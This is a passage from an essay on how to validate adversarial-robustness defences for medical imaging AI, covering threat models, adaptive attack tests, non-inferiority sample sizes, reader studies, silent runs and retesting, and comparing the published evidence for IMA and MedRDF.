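| Comparison with the undefended device on external data | Diagnoses correctly | Clinical guidance; the undefended comparator is an addition |
| Reader study | Diagnoses correctly in clinicians' hands | Clinical guidance; attacked scans are an addition |
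| Silent prospective run | Diagnoses correctly in routine use | Clinical guidance |
| Live study or trial | Patients are better off | Clinical guidance |
| Monitoring, and retesting after updates | All three | Clinical guidance; repeated attack tests are an addition |

### A claim that a test could refute

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For clinical claims, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) provide DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for the first small studies in live care, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Its early items, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, include the medical condition, the intended patients and users, and the device's place in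 the care pathway.

A combined claim for an invented device might have two parts:

- On chest X-rays of adults at the hospitals that will use it, the device's sensitivity for a collapsed lung is less than two percentage points below that of the undefended version.
- If an attacker who knows everything about the device except its future random draws changes each pixel by at most two grey levels and submits the image up to ten times, sensitivity is still above 50%.

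The manufacturer would have to fix these numbers before testing, and show that changes of two grey levels don't alter radiologists' readings.

The robustness claim should not depend on keeping the design secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each scan meet both conditions. The network's weights fail the first, because replacing them means retraining and revalidating the device. A fixed seed built into every copy is also doubtful, because someone who obtains one copy may be able to read it.

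Other clinical checklists cover later steps. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an existing standard for accuracy studies. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers final trial reports. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, they add 15 and 14 items respectively, including the algorithm's version and an analysis of its errors. All these checklists concern what researchers report, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following DECIDE-AI does not in itself show that a study is well designed.

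### Attacking the finished device

The test should use the exact version of the system that hospitals will receive, with its weights, image preparation, noise, voting rule and thresholds fixed. Developers should attack it first, but they have an interest in the result, so outsiders should attack it too. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a new defence, only one re-tested existing defences, which means few defences get an outside test.

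An independent team could look in the paper describing a defence for reasons why the defence might fail, then build attacks to test those ideas. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used this method on thirteen published defences. The team would need the code and the trained network. When Athalye and colleagues tested the defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

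The attack has to pass through the whole device, including any windowing and rounding to 8 bits. If it fails, the team must show that the attack itself was not at fault. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that would suit a medical device:

- run the same attack on an undefended or deliberately weakened version, where it should succeed;
- double the number of steps, which should not produce more errors if the attack has converged;
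- include an attack that uses only the predicted label, even if it takes more than 100,000 queries;
- count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does.

The last check can greatly change the result. Three attacks that each fool the device on 30% of images could together fool it on 90% if each succeeds on different images.

For a randomised device, Carlini and colleagues suggest first running the attack with the randomness fixed to a single draw. If the attack fails even then, it is probably not working properly. Once it succeeds, the team can restore the randomness gradually and see whether the success rate falls. The final test should also allow for the repeated submissions that Lucas and colleagues warn about. If the threat model allows ten submissions, an image should count as safe only if the device classifies it correctly all ten times. For 300 images, that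 means 3,000 runs, which would take about three hours at the 3.8 seconds per X-ray reported for MedRDF.

Some devices also adjust themselves to each image, as the zero-shot version of PromptSmooth does. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of such defences and found that none was significantly better than a static one, and that some weakened the underlying network. The team should therefore attack the network both with and without the adjustment.

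Passing every check would not prove that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy it.

### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose the team attacks one scan from each of 300 randomly chosen patients, all of whom the device classifies correctly, and every attack fails. If the attacks would work on a share p of all such patients, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when

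p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1%. If three of the 300 attacks succeed, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

The bound applies only to the attacks the team tried, on patients like those in the sample, so a different attack could work on a larger share of patients. Croce and Hein broke the photograph model by changing only the attack's loss function. Testing more images with the original attack would have given a more precise estimate of that attack's success rate without revealing the model's weakness to the modified one.

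Random alterations would be an even weaker test. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, as in an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

A realistic defence will fail on many images. If it withstands the attacks for 60% of 300 diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 66%. That result would support the hypothetical claim of more than 50%, but not a claim of more than 55%.

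### Comparing the defended and undefended devices

Kulkarni and colleagues distinguish internal validation, on data from the same source as the training data, from external validation, on data from a source not used in training. They note that only a fraction of published studies report external validation. In one of their examples, a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from two hospitals had learned to exploit the difference in how common the disease was at each. In another, differences between scanners remained after careful image processing, and a model could still easily identify the source of each image.

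The external data should therefore come from several hospitals and types of scanner not used in training. The attack tests need external data too, because robustness may not transfer to new data either, as with Dong and colleagues' CLIP model on PadChest.

Reliable labels matter when the expected difference between the two versions is small. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which agreement among radiologists rose from 41.8% after their first independent readings to 96.8% after they discussed and settled their disagreements.

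The most efficient design is paired, with both versions of the device reading the same scans. Reviewers can judge the risk of bias in such a study with QUADAS-C, a tool for comparisons of diagnostic tests. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, they use it to check whether the comparison was paired or randomised, and whether those who interpreted one test were blind to the result of the other.

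A clinical validation should aim to show non-inferiority, meaning that any loss of sensitivity is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence, because a small study can miss a large loss. Han and colleagues, for example, compared defended and undefended networks on a main X-ray test set of only 202 images. Even if all 202 images had come from patients with the disease and the two networks had disagreed on only 5% of them, the confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity would have extended about three percentage points either way.

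The number of diseased patients needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / M².

Here d is the share of diseased patients in whom exactly one version finds the disease (the discordant results), and M is the margin. With 1.96 in the formula, a device whose true loss equals the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of success if the two versions are equally sensitive. With d = 0.05 and M = 0.02, n is about 980 diseased patients. In a screening programme where 0.5% of people have the disease, finding that many means screening about 196,000 people.

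The required sample size grows quickly if the versions disagree more often or if the defence actually lowers sensitivity. The table gives approximate sizes for the same power and error rate.

| Margin (points) | True loss (points) | Discordant results | Diseased patients | People screened at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5% | 440 | 87,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 5% | 980 | 196,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 1,960 | 392,000 |
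| 2 | 1 | 5% | 3,920 | 784,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 3,920 | 784,000 |

Most defences in the medical studies reduce clean accuracy, so the row with a true loss of one point is probably more realistic than the rows with no loss. If the true loss is two points or more, no sample size will help, because the device is not within the margin.

Suppose a study has 981 diseased patients, and the defended and undefended versions of a device disagree on 49 of them. If the defended version misses 27 that the undefended one finds, and finds the other 22, the estimated loss is 0.5 points and the confidence limit is 1.9, so the device passes. With a split of 28 and 21, the limit is 2.1 and the device fails. The result can depend on a single patient, which is one reason to fix the margin and the analysis beforehand.

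Testing specificity requires screening far fewer people, since healthy people are plentiful. If 5% of results were discordant, about 15,700 healthy people would be enough to rule out a loss of half a percentage point. Subgroups are harder to test, because ruling out a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity separately in each of five groups would take about 980 patients with the disease per group.

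### Clinicians using the output

A radiologist who reads the scan as well as the device's output may correct the device's mistakes or follow them. Suppose an attack lowers the undefended device's sensitivity to 0% and the defended one's to 60%. If radiologists find 80% of the cases that the device misses and accept all its correct findings, final sensitivity is 80% without the defence and 92% with it. The defence then raises the device's own sensitivity by 60 points but final sensitivity by only 12. Similarly, if the defence lowered the device's sensitivity on unaltered scans by two points, final sensitivity would fall by 0.4 points.

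Only a reader study can show whether radiologists overrule the device that often. In one possible design, each radiologist reads the same scans alone, with the undefended device and with the defended one. The three readings are several weeks apart and in random order, and the radiologist doesn't know which version of the device produced the output. Most of the scans must be unaltered, because readers who expect altered images will be more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. The few others carry attacks that worked on at least one version.

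The study needs enough radiologists as well as enough patients. If ten radiologists each read the same 300 patients' scans, the study has 3,000 readings but still only ten readers and 300 patients. Vasey and colleagues say that clinicians who use the system should count as study participants, because their experience can change how well it works. Their trust in the system also changes as they see it succeed and fail, but DECIDE-AI leaves trust out because there is no agreed way to measure it.

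### From a silent run to live care

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the device analyses each new scan but clinicians don't see its output. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, this can test accuracy on incoming cases, speed, technical reliability and compatibility with the hospital's data. Because nobody acts on the output, a silent run can't show directly whether the device saves work or changes decisions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that researchers use different terms for such runs and lack formal guidance on running them.

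The hospital could run the device with and without its defence on the same scans. If the two versions disagree on 5% of 10,000 scans, experts need to check only those 500 to count how many more cases one version finds than the other. Expressing that count as a percentage of all cases also requires an estimate of how many of the 10,000 patients have the disease. The hospital should save the exact input, the device's version and any random seed with each result.

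The clinical literature sometimes uses "adversarial" to mean difficult or unusual inputs rather than deliberate attacks. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* requires researchers to document a stress test with "adversarial inputs" before they move on from the silent stage. Its examples are images with severe metal artefacts or unusual anatomy, so a manufacturer could meet the requirement without running any attacks.

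After the silent run, a small live study can look for safety problems, and a randomised trial can then test whether patients do better with the device. Neither is likely to show whether the defence protects patients from attackers. If attackers alter one scan in 10,000, a trial with 100,000 patients would include about ten altered scans, split between the two groups.

The benefit of the defence would therefore have to be calculated. Suppose the paired study rules out a loss of more than two percentage points of sensitivity on unaltered scans, and the attack test shows that sensitivity under attack rises from zero to at least 54%. The defence then breaks even if attackers alter 2/(2 + 54), or about 3.6%, of diseased patients' scans, and at a lower share if the true loss is smaller. No trial of the device can show whether attackers alter that many, because that depends on crime and hospital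 security. A manufacturer could honestly claim that the defence does little harm and would help under stated attacks, but not that a trial has shown patients to be safer from attack.

### Retesting after updates

A device's accuracy can decline as scanners, patients and hospital procedures change. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend continuously comparing its output with human labels on a sample of scans, and retraining the device if performance falls below a set threshold. One hospital will struggle to notice a small decline. If it screens 20,000 people a year and 0.5% have the disease, it sees 100 diseased patients a year, and an observed sensitivity of 90% has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. Manufacturers would have to combine results from many hospitals to detect a smaller change.

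This monitoring can't detect a loss of robustness, because almost all the scans it covers are unaltered. The attack tests should therefore be repeated after every change to the weights, the image preparation, the decision threshold, the noise level or the number of noisy copies. A newly published attack is also a reason to retest, even if the device hasn't changed.

The team has to run the attacks again on the new version of the model. Reusing the altered images from the previous test is a quick first check, but it isn't enough because the team made those images against the old version. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, images made against another network lowered a defended classifier's accuracy much less than a direct attack did.

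Vasey and colleagues allow researchers to modify a system during early clinical evaluation if they do so safely and report the changes, but expect later comparative trials to use a fixed version. The final attack test should use that version. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire released models in routine practice.

### Cost, outdated attacks and ethics

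The whole sequence would be expensive, and many devices reach the market with less evidence. *AI as an intervention* notes that prospective validation in general is expensive, especially randomised trials. *Transforming sepsis management* cites reviews which found that prospective clinical trials supported fewer than 10% of FDA-authorised AI devices. It may seem unreasonable to require more evidence for a defence than for the device it protects.

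But most of the expensive steps test the device itself, and a manufacturer should consider them whether or not the device has a defence. Some manufacturers already carry them out. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial for one eye-imaging product and prospective studies for several others, although some products have only retrospective evidence. A silent run can also be fairly simple to arrange. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a British hospital trust approved one as a service evaluation because it didn't change patients' care.

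The defence's own costs are the attack test and the large paired comparison. Archives can supply many of the 980 diseased patients without the need to screen 196,000 people, though archived cases may leave out cancers that everyone missed. If 980 is still too many, the manufacturer can choose a three-point margin and disclose that choice. The objection remains serious for a rare disease, and a hospital might do better to spend the money on access control and file signing.

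Another objection is that attack results go out of date. Carlini and colleagues dated their checklist 18 February 2019 and expected the common mistakes to change. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack a year later. A passed test is therefore provisional, and the report should state the test date, the attacks used and the device's version. A successful attack remains valid for as long as that version is in use, and a correct certificate doesn't go out of date within its stated radius.

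None of these tests requires altering a scan on which a patient's treatment depends, which would be unethical. The team can attack copies of scans on a separate computer, and the reader study can use scans of patients whose treatment has ended. To test the network between scanner and archive, a hospital could send a scan of a plastic test object. These substitutes can't fully reproduce how busy staff would react to a real attack, so some uncertainty will remain.

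### How far two defences have got

The margin-based method IMA and the randomised method MedRDF both have results on medical images. The table compares the published evidence with the proposed sequence.

| Step | IMA | MedRDF |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | L2 budgets, with the margin cap set by eye | L-infinity budgets common for photographs; unclear whether the attacker knows about the filter and the vote |
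| Attack test | PGD on 400 CT images; AutoAttack added later | Five attacks, probably on the network alone |
| Independent adaptive attack | None known | None known |
| Accuracy lost on unaltered images | 4.5 points on CT | 1.0 point on chest X-rays |
| External comparison with the undefended device | None known | None known |
| Reader study, silent run or live study | None known | None known |

IMA has better evidence of resisting attacks but loses more accuracy on unaltered images. On the COVID-19 scans, it classified 18 fewer of the 400 unaltered images correctly than the undefended network. Even if the two networks disagreed on only those 18, the upper confidence limit on the loss would be 6.5 points, so IMA with those settings would clearly fail a two-point margin for accuracy. Its developers would have to find a lower cap or an earlier stopping point that preserves more accuracy, then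 repeat the attack tests on that version.

MedRDF's one-point loss is more promising, but its robustness claim will stay unproven until someone attacks the complete system. An attack with 100 steps and 100 copies per step passes 10,000 copies through the network, as many as one MedRDF vote uses. If calculating gradients triples the time, attacking 300 X-rays would take about an hour at the reported speed, making this one of the least demanding tests in the sequence.

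Han and colleagues went further than either by using an external test set and six radiologists, but the radiologists only rated saliency maps and the robustness tests used PGD. More recently, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared network designs rather than defences, and they say they did not evaluate prospective clinical performance. No published study appears to have measured how clinicians diagnose when using the output of a defended imaging device, on either unaltered or attacked scans.
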